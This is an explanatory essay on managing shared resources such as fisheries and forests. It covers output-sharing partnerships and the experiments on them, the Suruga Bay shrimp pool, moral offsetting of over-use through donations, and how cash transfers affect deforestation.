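The same calculation applies to competing firms. Suppose nine firms make the same product at a cost of 20 per unit, and the price is 140 minus the number of units they sell. Working separately, they sell 108 units at a price of 32. If they form three partnerships that share revenue, they sell 60 units at 80, as a monopolist would. The firms gain 2,304 in profit, but their customers lose 4,032 because they pay more and buy less.

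Cartels usually have to worry that members will secretly sell more than they agreed, and may deter them by threatening a price war. In a revenue-sharing partnership nobody is tempted to sell more, so no threat is necessary. An outsider would see three groups competing hard with one another. Heintzelman and colleagues warn competition authorities about this, and mention that law firms, medical practices and consultancies are often revenue-sharing partnerships.

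If a fishing partnership sells to a market with few other suppliers, fishing less may both protect the stock and raise the price of fish. The fishers' higher income then overstates the benefit to society.

### Twelve people at computers

*Output Sharing in Partnerships as a Common Pool Resource Management Instrument* (Schott et al., 2007) reports a laboratory test of the idea. Twelve people at a time played 15 rounds. In each round, every player divided 28 units of effort between a safe activity and a shared resource. The safe activity paid 3.25 per unit, and the shared resource paid 32.5 per unit minus 0.09375 times the total effort put into it. The efficient total was 156 units. In equilibrium, twelve players working separately would put in 288 units, three output-sharing groups of four would put in 156, and two such groups of six would put in about 92.

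The researchers compared players on their own with groups of four and groups of six. Group size clearly affected total effort, and groups of four came close to the efficient level. Changing the groups every round instead of keeping them the same made little difference to total effort, but it made the players' earnings more equal.

The players in that experiment could not talk to one another, as real partners would. Buckley, Mestelman and colleagues (2018) therefore added chat windows in *The Effects of Communication on the Partnership Solution to the Commons*. They ran four sessions for each of twelve combinations of sharing and talking, with 576 participants in total. The table shows six of the combinations. Its last column gives the profit from the resource at the average level of effort, as a share of the maximum.

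| Sharing | Who could talk | Total effort | Expected effort | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nobody | 284 | 288 | 32% |
| None | All twelve | 263 | Below 288 | 53% |
| Fixed groups of four | Nobody | 150 | 156 | Over 99% |
| Fixed groups of four | Partners | 228 | 234 | 79% |
| Groups changed each round | Current partners | 187 | 156 to 234 | 96% |
| Groups changed each round | A separate, fixed group | 167 | 156 | Over 99% |

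Partners who can talk may agree to stop free-riding and compete with the other groups. If they succeed completely, each group behaves like a single user, so the diversion effect disappears and only the internalization effect still limits their effort. In the bay, this would raise the total from 60 boat-days to 90. In the laboratory, talking among fixed partners undid more than half of the reduction in effort that sharing had achieved, but less than a third of the gain in profit, because profit falls only slowly at first as effort rises above the efficient level.

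Buckley and colleagues suggest changing the partnerships regularly and keeping partners anonymous. This worked in the laboratory, but it would be hard to arrange in a harbour where everyone can see whose boat is out. They also suggest forming fewer, larger groups when partners are likely to talk. If each group acted as a team, two groups of six would use 208 units of effort, compared with 234 for three groups of four.

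The two experiments had few sessions and are not fully independent. Nine of the twelve sessions without talking came from the 2007 study. The predictions were still surprisingly accurate, given that players had only about an hour to learn the game.

Players can apparently also find the right number of groups themselves. In *Size Matters (in Output-Sharing Groups)* (Cherry, Salant and Uler, 2010), participants voted on how many groups to form and in most cases chose the efficient number. Identical players have good reason to agree, since the number that is best for them collectively is also best for each of them. Fishers with different boats and skills may find it harder to agree.

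### The shrimp fishers of Suruga Bay

A Japanese census in 1988 counted 147 fishing groups that pooled their income. Heintzelman and colleagues cite interviews by the economists Jean-Philippe Platteau and Erika Seki with skippers who fish for glass shrimp. Most of the skippers pooled their income to avoid the costs of crowding into the best spots. They also thought that fishing less would raise prices, and Platteau and Seki's price data supported them. None gave steadier income as a reason, even though pooling can insure fishers against a bad week.

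Pooling remains a minority choice even in Japan, as Seki and Platteau note in *Coordination and Pooling Arrangements in Japanese Coastal Fisheries*. According to Buckley and colleagues, Japanese fishers who pool have consistently higher catches per unit of effort than others in the same fishery and area. The likely reason is that the pools spread their boats out better, or that better fishers join them. The difference cannot come from pooling leaving more fish in the water, because neighbouring fishers draw on the same stock and would benefit just as much.

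Uchida and Baba, in *Fishery management and the pooling arrangement in the Sakuraebi Fishery in Japan*, describe the pool that fishes for sakuraebi, a small pink shrimp, in Suruga Bay. The fishery has 120 boats that work in pairs, each pair pulling one net. Before the pool formed, crews watched each other on the quay so that nobody could leave first. Boats collided as crews competed for the best spots, and one skipper threw a burning torch into another crew's net.

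Five boat owners tried pooling in 1966. In the spring of 1968, a huge catch drove the price so low that the fishers threw more than half of one day's shrimp back into the sea. By that autumn, each of the three fishing districts had its own pool.

Three competing pools did not produce restraint, although they seem similar to the partnership solution. Competition between the districts became intense, and they often broke their agreements with each other. As in the laboratory groups whose members could talk, neighbours in the same district could work together against the other two. They also had a reason to land more because each district's cooperative kept a 3 per cent fee on that district's sales. In 1977 the fishers merged the pools into one and shared the fee as well.

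In a single pool of 120 boats, each boat receives less than 1 per cent of the boats' share of the revenue, which gives its crew a strong incentive to free-ride. The fishers prevent this through a committee of 21 owners and skippers, which meets every day during the season and decides whether to fish, where each pair of boats will go and how much it will catch. Some costs, including fuel in two of the three districts, come out of the pool before the fishers divide the rest, while owners pay for their own maintenance. At the auction, each box carries the name of a boat, so everyone can see who brought in least.

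In practice the fishers put in too much effort, not too little. All 60 pairs go out, although half of them could land the whole catch and the committee tells the other half not to lower their nets. Owners also keep up with each other's equipment, because nobody wants to be seen as living off somebody else's investment. The model leaves out the pride and concern for neighbours' opinions that motivate them.

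The pool has been good for incomes. In 1993 a boat owner received more than $200,000 for about 50 nights of fishing, before maintenance costs. Much of this comes from control over the price, since Suruga Bay is the only place in Japan where boats fish for sakuraebi commercially. Before the committee existed, daily landings ranged from 45 to 165 tons. The committee held them near 60 tons, about as much as local processors could dry in the sun. The inflation-adjusted price rose from under 1,000 yen a kilo to around 2,000 or more.

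The effect on the shrimp is much less certain. The committee sets the catch mainly by market conditions, and when Uchida and Baba wrote, scientists had no estimate of the total stock. The fishers avoid young shrimp in the autumn so that the shrimp can grow and spawn. But annual landings, usually 3,000 to 5,000 tons, fell to 312 tons in 2018 and about 100 the year after, according to Nippon.com's *Sakuraebi* (2026). The Sasakawa Peace Foundation attributes the longer-term decline to rapid progress in fishing technology and probably also to roads, breakwaters and industry along the coast.

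Landings can also fall because fishers choose to catch less, so these figures do not measure the stock directly. But the catch collapsed even though the pool had existed for half a century. Shizuoka Prefecture's *Suruga Bay's Sakura Shrimp* (2025) reports that the fishers still use the pool, now together with trial fishing to check on the shrimp.

### Did sharing meat protect the game?

Heintzelman and colleagues suggest that Japanese fishers who share their catch have rediscovered a very old practice. Hunter-gatherers who survived into modern times typically shared their kill and worked short hours, yet they ate well enough for the anthropologist Marshall Sahlins to call theirs the "original affluent society". In 2001 Wolfram Kägi of the University of St. Gallen argued that sharing gave hunters less reason to hunt and so kept them from wiping out their game, whether or not anyone intended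 this.

Kägi reports that traditional hunters often took less than their surroundings could supply. The model produces the same result when people share too widely, as the nine fishers do in two partnerships. In many Arctic communities, meat also goes to households that neither hunt nor help pay for the hunt. If a hunter cares more about his own family's meat than about the meat those households get, sharing with them reduces his incentive to hunt, much as a tax on revenue reduces a fisher's incentive to fish.

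Other explanations fit the same facts. A small population with simple weapons may leave plenty of game however it divides the meat. Where people cannot store meat, a second large animal is worth little to a hunter whose family is still eating the first, so he may stop early even if he shares with nobody. Sharing may also have spread as insurance, because a hunter who comes home with nothing can eat from a neighbour's kill and return the favour later. If people must contribute to stay in the arrangement, or if good hunters gain respect and influence, sharing may not discourage hunting at all.

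Looking only at surviving societies can also mislead, because groups that exhausted their game may have starved, moved away or taken up farming. If those groups shared their meat just as widely, sharing cannot explain why the others survived.

The laboratory results give another reason to doubt that sharing protected the game. Free-riding would have protected it, because some members would have hunted less. But members of a hunting band live together, talk every day and know who stayed in camp, and under those conditions partners can agree to stop free-riding.

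A convincing test would compare communities that hunt similar animals, in similar numbers, but share differently. Buckley and colleagues mention two fishing communities in Tonga that come closer to this than most. Fishers from 'Uiha share within fixed groups, while those from Lofanga share informally with changing partners and catch significantly more per unit of effort. This is consistent with the laboratory finding that partners who talk to each other fish less when the groups keep changing. But the two communities may also differ in their boats, numbers and fishing grounds, and since both share, the comparison cannot show what would happen to the fish if they stopped sharing.

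## Can an over-user make up for the harm by giving the profits away?

Some people who knowingly take too much from a commons plan to make up for it with the money they earn. A fisher might pay back the others in the bay or send the money to a clinic abroad that needs it more. Either way, he fishes as much as before, so the question is whether his gift does more good than his fishing does harm.

### What one fisher's gift can cover

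At the equilibrium of 108 boat-days, each of the nine fishers earns 144. Suppose one of them gives away his 144. His fishing still costs the others about 270 in all, because if he had stayed ashore, the other eight would have expanded to 106.7 boat-days between them and earned about 178 each instead of 144.

His fishing therefore earns him 144 and costs the others 270. If he hands them the whole 144, they are still 126 short, and he can make up the difference only with money from somewhere else.

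A gift to outsiders can still do net good if each unit of money does them more than about 1.9 times as much good as it would do the other fishers, because 270 is about 1.9 times 144. This is a modest requirement. Economists often assume that an extra dollar does twice as much good for someone with half the income. On that assumption, anyone with less than about 53 per cent of the other fishers' income would meet it.

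A gift to outsiders has to do much more good if the other eight cannot expand, perhaps because their boats already go out whenever the weather allows. Without him, each of their 96 boat-days would earn 12 more, so his fishing costs them 1,152. To make up for that, the gift has to do eight times as much good as the same money would do in the bay. Neither figure includes losses beyond the fishing fleet, such as harm to seabirds that eat the same fish.

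### Would someone else take the fish anyway?

People who profit from harmful work often say that if they stopped, somebody else would do it. This replaceability argument largely holds for the fish stock. When one fisher stops fishing, the others replace 10⅔ of his 12 boat-days, and the stock rises only from 22.9 to 23.8 per cent of its unfished size.

The argument that others would have caught the fish anyway is less convincing about the money, because they would also have earned the profit. Of the 270 they would gain, 142 is profit on the boat-days they would take over from him, and 128 comes from better fishing on the days they already work. So his gift of 144 is almost entirely money his competitors would otherwise have had, and he has made their fishing worse while earning it.

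The argument works best for a fisher whose costs are lower than his replacements'. Under open access, newcomers keep revenue per boat-day at 20 whether he fishes or not. If a boat-day costs him only 4, he earns a profit of 16 without making anyone worse off, because the people he displaces were only covering their costs. Judged only by the effects, he does nothing wrong by earning that money and giving it away. A fisher with ordinary costs is just as replaceable, but he has no profit to give.

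Cullity (2019), in *Climate harms*, considers a similar objection about carbon emissions, that no individual seems to make a difference because if one person's emissions did not trigger a storm, somebody else's would a moment later. A common reply is to calculate expected harm. Nobody knows which emissions will trigger a disaster, so each person's emissions carry a share of the total risk in proportion to their size.

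Cullity estimates that an average person in a high-emitting country is responsible over a lifetime for an expected quarter of a death and 290 cases of serious harm, such as needing emergency aid. This assumes that warming levels off at about 1.8 degrees and its effects last 1,000 years. Buying offsets would cost this person about $500 a year. Cullity accepts that much of the estimate is open to question, and thinks a stronger argument for offsetting is based on what emitters do together. The estimate also leaves out other people's responses. If one household's restraint makes fuel slightly cheaper and others burn more of it, the household's effect is smaller than estimated, as in the bay.

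### Caring about the gift or about the result

If all nine fishers give away everything they earn, the outcome depends on what they want from giving. In 1990 the economist James Andreoni distinguished caring about the good that donations do from enjoying the act of giving, which he called warm glow.

If each fisher wants only to make his own gift as large as possible, he maximizes his own profit. He works 12 boat-days, just as a selfish fisher would, and the nine fishers give 1,296 in total. If they instead care about the total that reaches one shared cause, they maximize their joint profit by fishing 60 boat-days together, and they give 3,600. They are equally generous in both cases because they keep nothing.

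The fishers also have to support the same cause. Suppose they care only about results, but some want to fund a clinic and others a school. The two groups then compete for fish, and the number of causes has the same effect as the number of selfish fishers.

| What each fisher wants | Total effort | Total given |
|---|---|---|
| The largest gift of his own | 108 | 1,296 |
| The most for his cause, with three causes | 90 | 2,700 |
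| The most for his cause, with two causes | 80 | 3,200 |
| The most for one shared cause | 60 | 3,600 |

A fisher may raise more money for a cause by not fishing than by fishing and donating the profits. Suppose nine fishers support the same cause. Eight of them each want to make the largest gift they can, while the ninth wants the cause to receive as much as possible. The ninth does best to stay ashore. The other eight then give about 178 each, or 1,422 in all, which is 126 more than the cause would receive if he also fished and donated.

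Most donors probably have both motives. If they put any weight on the size of their own gifts, they fish for more than 60 boat-days, just as fishers who care partly about one another do.

### Paying to undo the damage

A donor can also spend the money repairing the harm itself. Travellers do this when they buy carbon offsets, which pay for someone else to emit less or to remove carbon from the air.

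Kotchen (2007), in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods for Bads*, modeled what happens when people buy offsets because they care about the environment and get no warm glow from giving. Each person divides their wealth between a polluting good and donations that improve the environment. Each unit of the polluting good does β units of damage, so someone who buys x units and donates y makes a net contribution of y − βx.

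People whose wealth is below a certain threshold donate nothing, and they do more damage as they get richer. People above the threshold donate all their wealth beyond it, but they don't cancel out their own damage until their wealth reaches 1 + β times the threshold. Many people who buy offsets therefore still do net harm to the environment. The threshold is lower for people who care more about the environment.

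In one of Kotchen's examples, 200 people each have 100 to spend. If the private good is clean, they donate an average of 0.50 each. If each unit of the good does one unit of damage, they donate an average of 50.25 each but also do 49.75 of damage, so their net contribution is still 0.50 and the environment is in the same state. An offset market can therefore boom without improving the environment. As the population grows, net contributions shrink towards zero even though people keep buying offsets.

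Cleaner technology can lower environmental quality in this model, because people who do less damage per unit may buy more and donate less. In another example with two people, damage per unit falls from 0.45 to 0.05. Each person then buys about 50% more of the polluting good and cuts their donation from about 27 to 15. Environmental quality falls from about 43 to 37. This can happen only if people readily substitute private spending for environmental quality. If enough people donate nothing, cleaner technology is more likely to help, because those people have no donations to cut.

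Kotchen assumes that a unit of donations repairs a unit of damage. Carbon credits, the certificates sold as offsets, often repair far less. A forest owner who sells credits for leaving trees standing may never have planned to cut them down, and only the owner knows. Other projects fail outright, as when the Vatican arranged to offset its emissions with millions of new trees in Hungary and nobody planted them.

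*Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst and colleagues, 2024) combined studies covering about a fifth of all the credits issued up to then, and estimated that fewer than 16 per cent of those credits represented real emission cuts. The share was 68 per cent for projects that destroy the industrial gas HFC-23, but 25 per cent for preventing deforestation and 11 per cent for cleaner cooking stoves. A buyer of average credits from these projects would need more than six to offset one tonne.

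### Do people take more once they have given?

Giving could also lead people to take more. Psychologists use the term moral licensing for the tendency to behave worse after doing something good. This effect would matter most for people who had been holding back. A fisher working 12 boat-days would gain nothing by working more, but one who had kept to 6⅔ out of conscience might go back to 12 once he started giving. He would then earn 60 more, and the others would lose 117 after adjusting their own effort.

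*Does Absolution Promote Sin?* (Harding and Rapson, 2018) looks for such an effect in a carbon offset programme run by PG&E, a large Californian utility. Customers who joined paid an extra quarter of a cent per kilowatt-hour, or $1.35 a month on average, and PG&E used the money to offset the emissions from their electricity. The study compares 748 households that joined with 13,449 that never did.

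Electricity use rose by 1 to 3 per cent after households joined the offset programme. It had fallen by about 4 per cent over the previous six months, which suggests that people concerned about their emissions first tried to save electricity and then bought offsets instead. Someone who saves power only to limit their emissions has less reason to do so once those emissions are offset, so the rise can be explained without guilt or self-deception.

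The evidence is not strong. Households chose whether and when to join, so some may have signed up because they expected to use more power. The estimated rise in the first month was 1.8 per cent, on the edge of statistical significance, and the average effect over the longer run was close to zero.

Even a lasting 3 per cent rise would do little damage compared with the poor quality of many credits. Households pay to offset every kilowatt-hour, including the extra ones, so their net emissions would still fall as long as more than about 3 per cent of the credits represented real emissions cuts.

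In Memphis, Tennessee, households could choose how much green electricity to buy. *The Behavioral Response to Voluntary Provision of an Environmental Public Good* (Jacobsen, Kotchen and Vandenbergh, 2012) found that heavy electricity users were more likely to take part. According to Harding and Rapson, only households that bought a small amount changed their electricity use afterwards. A token payment may be enough to ease people's consciences, although those who bought more may have cared more to begin with. *Offsetting versus Mitigation Activities to Reduce CO2 Emissions*, a study of the United States and Germany, shows in theory that offsets can reduce net pollution without leading people to consume more.

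Experiments at work have produced conflicting results. For *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, List and Momeni hired more than 3,000 people online to transcribe images and paid part of their wages in advance. Workers could cheat by keeping the money and doing nothing, or by reporting readable images as unreadable. When the employer announced a donation to the children's charity UNICEF, 20 per cent more workers cheated. Chicago Booth's *Why Corporate Social Responsibility Can Backfire* reports that the increase was 30 per cent when the employer said the donation was on the workers' behalf. The journal version of List and Momeni's paper covers more than 1,500 workers and reports a 24 per cent increase.

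In a second experiment, List and Momeni moved money from wages to charity. Cheating rose by 25 per cent when they moved 5 per cent of the wage and by 53 per cent when they moved 29 per cent. Some of these workers may have cheated because they resented the lower pay.

Burbano and Chiles (2018) found the opposite in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Employee Misconduct*. They hired 697 people online to make five market research calls for an eyewear company. They secretly owned all the phone numbers, so they knew who had really called. Some workers read that the company gave a pair of glasses to a child in need for every pair it sold. In the researchers' fullest analysis, these workers falsely reported 0.65 fewer calls out of five, and the average among all workers was 2.5 false reports. Reading about the charity made no difference to how many bonuses they claimed dishonestly.

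Burbano and Chiles also point out that the main results in List and Momeni's 2017 draft were statistically significant only when the donation was made "on behalf of all workers". Companies seldom use this phrase, which matters for licensing because it gives workers credit for a good deed. In a later experiment, reported in *Mitigating Gig and Remote Worker Misconduct* (2022), Burbano and Chiles again found less misconduct when an employer stated its social or ethical values, though most of the effect disappeared if workers also learned that the employer might monitor them. In *Who Benefits from Corporate Social Responsibility?* (2021), Briscese, Feltovich and Slonim note other recent experiments in which a company's donations led employees to work harder.

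None of these workers gave away their own earnings, so the results are weak evidence about a fisher who does. Burbano and Chiles found that people who said they volunteered for charities misreported more calls. But the question about volunteering came after the task, and people who had lied about their calls may have lied about volunteering too.

### Can a gift excuse the harm?

Even if the gift does more good than the over-use does harm, and does not lead the donor to take more, philosophers disagree about whether it makes the harm acceptable.

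Foerster's *Moral Offsetting* describes a man called Jeff who gave up meat because of the harm to animals. He then works out that a $200 donation to animal charities would prevent as much harm as a year of eating meat would cause, so he donates and starts eating meat again. Foerster separates two things Jeff might hope for. The donation might make eating meat permissible, or eating meat might still be wrong but the donation might keep Jeff from being a worse person overall.

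Some apparent offsets need no excuse because they leave no harm behind. It would be wrong to drop a child at football practice and never come back, but a parent who collects the child afterwards has no wrong to offset. Similarly, a carbon offset that worked perfectly would stop the emissions from adding to warming. The blog post *Carbon offsetting ≠ moral offsetting* (2019) warns against confusing this with moral offsetting. Jeff's donation helps some animals, but others still suffer for his meals, and the fisher's gift to a clinic still leaves his neighbours with fewer fish.

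*Carbon Offsetting* (Baras, 2022) argues that emitting and then offsetting never has quite the same result as not emitting, and that results are not all that matters. One reason the results may differ is that weather is chaotic. A flight and its offset may change which storms occur, and so who suffers, even if the total amount of carbon is unchanged. Baras concludes that people should offset their emissions but that avoiding them is better.

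Foerster also sets aside cases in which someone can do good only by doing harm, such as stepping on a person's foot to reach five people who need rescuing. The fisher's case is different because, although his gift comes from fishing, he does not have to over-fish to give. If he kept to 6⅔ boat-days, he would still have 84 for the clinic.

Whether his gift excuses the over-fishing depends on the moral theory. On one theory, an act is right only if it belongs to the best set of things a person could do. The fisher could take less and still give, from savings if necessary, so over-fishing is wrong. On another version of this theory, the answer depends on what he would actually do otherwise. If he would give nothing unless he over-fished, his fishing is permissible as long as the gift does at least as much good as the over-fishing does harm, so the ratio of 1.9 is relevant again. Followers of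 Immanuel Kant ask whether he treats each person as an end and never merely as a means. Helping a patient at the clinic doesn't affect whether he has treated his neighbours that way.

Another problem is that the profits go to people other than those who were harmed. *Offsetting Risks to the Unjustly Advantaged* (2016) describes a hypothetical driver, Jennifer, whose car gives off a gas that raises the risk of cancer in a rich neighbourhood. The residents have a legitimate complaint even though they are rich. For $1,000 she could remove as much gas as she released, leaving them at no extra risk. If the same money would prevent more cancer in a poor neighbourhood, she has to choose between doing the most good and protecting the people she endangered.

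A 2022 talk at the University of Oxford's *Moral Philosophy Seminar* suggested that giving more to charity might make extra Sunday drives permissible, even if the charity is unrelated to carbon, but that such giving might not excuse breaking a duty owed to a particular person. On this view, a fisher who breaks an agreement with eight neighbours can't make it right by helping strangers. Someone who fishes on the high seas, where each of thousands of people loses very little, has a better case for making up for the harm this way.

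The seriousness of the harm matters too. In a discussion that began with her *Can we offset immorality?* (2016), Amanda Askell argued that people may at best offset trivial wrongs. A society that let people offset serious wrongs would be terrible to live in, and people who habitually offset their wrongs are likely to do more harm than people who try to be as moral as possible. Scott Alexander agreed in *Axiology, Morality, Law* (2017), where he argued that people can offset carbon emissions but not the destruction of a city. Over-fishing a bay is closer to carbon emissions, unless the fish are all the neighbours have to eat.

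### Charity in place of taxes

Charity may still be a good way to reduce inequality, even if it does not repair a commons. *The Big Tradeoff averted* (Zeytoon-Nejad, 2024) argues that charity can reduce inequality without the losses that Okun compared to a leaky bucket. In this account, heavy taxes discourage rich people from investing, which leaves poor people with fewer jobs, whereas tax breaks for donations preserve the incentive to work and invest. Donors can also choose the causes they support, so they may enjoy giving more than paying tax.

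Some evidence supports part of this argument. Zeytoon-Nejad cites Nicolas Duquette's estimate that donations fall by about 4 per cent when the after-tax cost of giving rises by 1 per cent. If donors respond that strongly, a tax break brings charities more money than it costs the government. But Zeytoon-Nejad makes the wider case without modelling how much the rich would give or how much of it would reach the poor. Donors can also claim tax breaks for gifts that may not help the poor, such as those to opera houses and their old universities.

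The case also assumes that the work is worth encouraging. In an overfished bay, a rich fisher's incentive to keep fishing leads him to harm the others, and a tax break for his donations leaves that incentive in place. Zeytoon-Nejad treats the commons separately and recommends tools such as limits, corrective taxes, tradable permits and property rights for it, rather than charity.

Its example is a prisoner's dilemma between two herders, who get 50 each if both graze a pasture lightly and 30 each if both graze it heavily. If only one grazes heavily, he gets 60 and the other gets 20. Two selfish herders will therefore both graze heavily, which leaves them with a combined 60 to give away instead of 100.

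Making both herders generous would not necessarily help. A herder who wants his own gift to be as large as possible will still graze heavily. One who wants the most money for a cause they both support will graze lightly whatever the other does, because grazing lightly raises their combined income by 20. A tax break rewards each donor for the size of his own gift, so it does not encourage him to maximize the total the cause receives.

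## Does giving money to users reduce what they take?

Suppose a charity gives each of the nine fishers 100 at the start of the season. This is a lump-sum transfer, a payment whose size does not depend on what the recipient does. It adds 100 to a fisher's income whether he works 11, 12 or 13 boat-days, so 12 is still his best choice and total effort stays at 108.

Outside the model, money can raise or lower what a user takes. A fisher with savings can buy a bigger boat and catch more, or stay ashore in a bad week and catch less. The effect also depends on who gets the money, because rich and poor users may treat the same resource differently.

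### Moving money between people who pay for protection

Looking after a commons often costs money. Fishers may jointly pay a warden to keep poachers out, which benefits all of them, whoever paid. Warr (1983), in *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution of Income*, proved that the warden's fund stays the same even if money moves towards the fishers who care most about the stock, as long as everyone whose income changes contributes both before and after.

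Suppose two fishers have 60 each, and each one's wellbeing is his own spending multiplied by the size of a shared fund. Each chooses to give 20 to the fund, so it holds 40 and each has 40 left to spend. If a tax then moves 10 from the second fisher to the first, the first gives 30 and the second gives 10. The fund is still 40, and both still spend 40. The first fisher has 10 more but the second gives 10 less, so giving the extra 10 himself returns the first to the position he chose before.

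In Warr's proof, what a contributor spends on himself depends only on prices and the size of the fund. Adding up all the contributors' budgets therefore gives an equation for the fund in which their incomes appear only as a total. Economists call this result the neutrality theorem. The fund can still be too small. If both fishers gave 30, each would have a wellbeing of 1,800 instead of 1,600, but moving money between them cannot make them give that much.

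*On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) shows that larger transfers do change the fund, because they change who contributes. If one fisher has 100 and the other has 20, the richer one gives 50 and the poorer one gives nothing. Making their incomes equal would shrink the fund from 50 to 40.

Neutrality also fails if people enjoy giving for its own sake, and it may fail if they contribute to several causes. *Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good* adds that it fails when contributors, such as countries, take into account how their gifts affect prices. *Income Redistribution and Public Good Provision* reports a laboratory test in which an unexpected redistribution left total contributions unchanged, though individuals adjusted their gifts by less than the theory predicts.

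In large groups the theorem may apply to very few people. *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian* (Faias, Moreno-García and Myles, 2019) reviews work showing that only the richest then contribute, and that transferring money to them from people who give nothing can make everyone better off. Suppose one fisher has 100 and gives 50 to protect the bay, while ten neighbours have 20 each and give nothing. If each neighbour hands him 1, he has 110 and gives 55. If wellbeing is the money a person keeps multiplied by the total given to the bay, each neighbour's rises from 1,000 (20 × 50) to 1,045 (19 × 55). The transfer protects the bay better but makes incomes less equal, and the neighbours have to act together because none of them would gain by handing over 1 alone.

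### Large users and small users

The American economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that groups with one dominant member are better at providing what all their members need. A member who gets most of the benefit may find it worth paying the whole cost, even if the others contribute nothing. Similarly, a user who takes most of the catch from a commons also bears most of the damage from overuse.

In the bay, Olson's argument applies to boats rather than cash. Suppose each of the nine fishers has the capacity to work at most 12 boat-days a season, which is what he works anyway. Eight of them each transfer half of their capacity to the ninth, who can now work up to 60. The eight work 6 boat-days each, 48 in total. The ninth earns the most by working 36 and leaving the rest of his capacity idle, because using it would make fishing worse for his own boats. Total effort falls from 108 to 84. The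 ninth earns 1,296 from fishing, and even the eight who gave up capacity earn more, 216 each instead of 144.

Suppose instead that the fishers are poor and none can afford a boat that can work more than 6⅔ boat-days. Their poverty keeps total effort at the efficient level of 60. If one of them inherits enough for a large boat, he works 33⅓ boat-days and total effort rises to about 87. If a charity buys larger boats for all nine, total effort rises to 108 and each fisher's profit drops from 400 to 144.

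Inequality therefore helped in one case and hurt in the other. *Wealth Inequality and Efficiency in the Commons* (Baland and Platteau, 1997) likewise finds that unequal wealth has an ambiguous effect on unregulated commons. *Inequality and Conservation on the Local Commons* finds a U-shaped relationship in a model where two users decide how many fish to leave for the next season. Greater inequality does not in general favour full conservation, since a user with a small stake in next season's catch has little reason to leave fish for it. When inequality is already high, increasing it further can raise efficiency, because one user in effect owns nearly all the fish.

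The private wealth that people bring to a shared resource complicates Olson's argument further. *Inequality, Market Imperfections, and the Voluntary Provision of Collective Goods* (Bardhan, Ghatak and Karaivanov, 2002) considers private inputs such as land, which is worth more with good irrigation. It finds that efficiency rises with equality among those who contribute to the shared input and among those who don't, but that some inequality between the two groups can be useful.

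Inequality also makes it harder for users to agree on rules. In a second paper (1998), Baland and Platteau show that the more unequal the users are, the less a crude rule can improve efficiency while still benefiting everyone. In the earlier version of the bay with unequal costs, one fisher has a cost of 4 and earns 784, while the other eight have a cost of 22 and earn 100 each. A limit of 6⅔ boat-days for everyone would raise the profit of the eight to about 387 each. The low-cost fisher's profit would fall to about 507, so he would oppose the limit even though it would more than double the bay's total profit.

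### Cash for poor families in Mexico and Indonesia

Governments have given money to millions of poor people who live near forests, for reasons unrelated to the forests. Mexico's programme, Oportunidades, paid families whose children attended school and had regular health checks. It reached 40 per cent of rural households and raised recipients' incomes by a third on average. Alix-Garcia, McIntosh and colleagues (2013), in *The Ecological Footprint of Poverty Alleviation*, used satellite images to measure how forests near 58,587 villages changed between 2000 and 2003.

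The government used a poverty index to select villages for the programme, and enrolment jumped at a cutoff. Villages just on either side of the cutoff were almost equally poor, and their forest cover did not differ in 1994, before the programme, so any jump in clearing at the cutoff is probably due to the money. Comparing all villages with and without the programme would mislead, because the poorest villages received the money and they may clear land at a different rate anyway.

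Among villages that did not qualify for the programme, 4.9 per cent lost some forest. The programme raised the chance of losing forest by 1.8 to 3.8 percentage points. Among villages that cleared forest, it increased the area cleared by 15 to 33 per cent. Some of these estimates are only weakly significant.

Household surveys from the programme's pilot, which randomly assigned 506 villages to receive the money early or late, suggest why. Recipients ate beef on 29 per cent more days and drank milk on 23 per cent more, and raising cattle takes far more land than growing beans. Recipients did not noticeably expand their own herds or fields, but in places with few roads their better-off neighbours, who did not qualify for the money, expanded theirs. The number of cows these neighbours owned rose by about 12 per cent in the most isolated villages and 3 per cent in the best connected.

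The pattern of clearing was similar, with a significant increase only where roads were poor. Alix-Garcia and colleagues think this is partly because good roads spread the clearing to other villages, where the comparison misses it. If ten villages share a market, each supplies about a tenth of the extra beef that any one of them eats. Comparing a village that received money with one that did not would then show only a tenth of the clearing that the money caused. With a good enough road network, the comparison would show no effect, however much forest was cleared elsewhere. By a rough calculation, the extra land needed for the recipients' beef and milk was about twenty times the measured deforestation, though much of that land would not have been forest.

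Indonesia's PKH programme gave cash to poor families on condition that they used schools and clinics. It had no environmental aims. Ferraro and Simorangkir (2020), in *Conditional cash transfers to alleviate poverty also reduced deforestation in Indonesia*, compared villages as the programme spread between 2008 and 2012, and estimated that it reduced the loss of tree cover by 30 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 10 to 50 per cent). Their data covered 7,468 forested villages and 266,533 recipient households, according to Sustainability Times. About half of the forest saved was primary forest, and the effect was larger where more households took part.

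Ferraro and Simorangkir give two likely reasons. Farmers who lose a harvest can clear forest to make up for it, and a regular payment replaces this form of insurance. Recipients can also buy things they used to take from the forest. Surveys elsewhere make the insurance explanation plausible. Before the Ugandan trial described below, more than a quarter of forest owners reported cutting trees to pay for emergencies or large bills such as school fees.

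Diet may account for much of the difference between the two countries. Simorangkir told Mongabay (2020) that the Mexican result was unlikely in Indonesia because Indonesia imports most of its beef. That explains why Indonesian villages did not clear land for pasture, but ranchers abroad could still have cleared land to meet the demand, which a comparison of Indonesian villages could not detect. The two studies also used different methods, and Simorangkir's slides on the Indonesian study list a comparison across several countries as future work. So far, giving people money seems to reduce clearing where poor people clear land mainly to survive bad years, and to increase it where they mainly supply goods that people buy more of as they grow richer.

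### Paying people to leave trees standing

A conditional payment is made only if the recipient limits extraction. In forestry and farming, these schemes are called payments for ecosystem services. They should work more reliably than unconditional cash because an owner who fells a tree loses the payment. They can still fail, because owners may enrol only land they never meant to clear, or may take the money and clear land elsewhere (known as leakage).

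The best evidence comes from *Cash for carbon* (Jayachandran, de Laat and colleagues, 2017), a randomised trial in 121 villages in western Uganda. In 60 of them, chosen by public lottery, a local charity offered forest owners 70,000 shillings ($28) a year for each hectare they left uncleared. The average owner had about 2 hectares, so the offer was worth $56 a year, or 5 per cent of average household income. Owners had to enrol all their primary forest, which stopped them offering only the parts they had no plans to clear. Monitors made spot checks, and the charity paid at the end of each year.

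Only 32 per cent of the owners enrolled. Even so, tree cover fell by 4.2 per cent in the villages with the offer, compared with 9.1 per cent in the others. The satellite images covered whole villages, including land outside the scheme, and showed no sign that owners had moved their cutting to nearby land. Jayachandran and colleagues valued the delay in carbon emissions at 2.4 times the cost of the programme.

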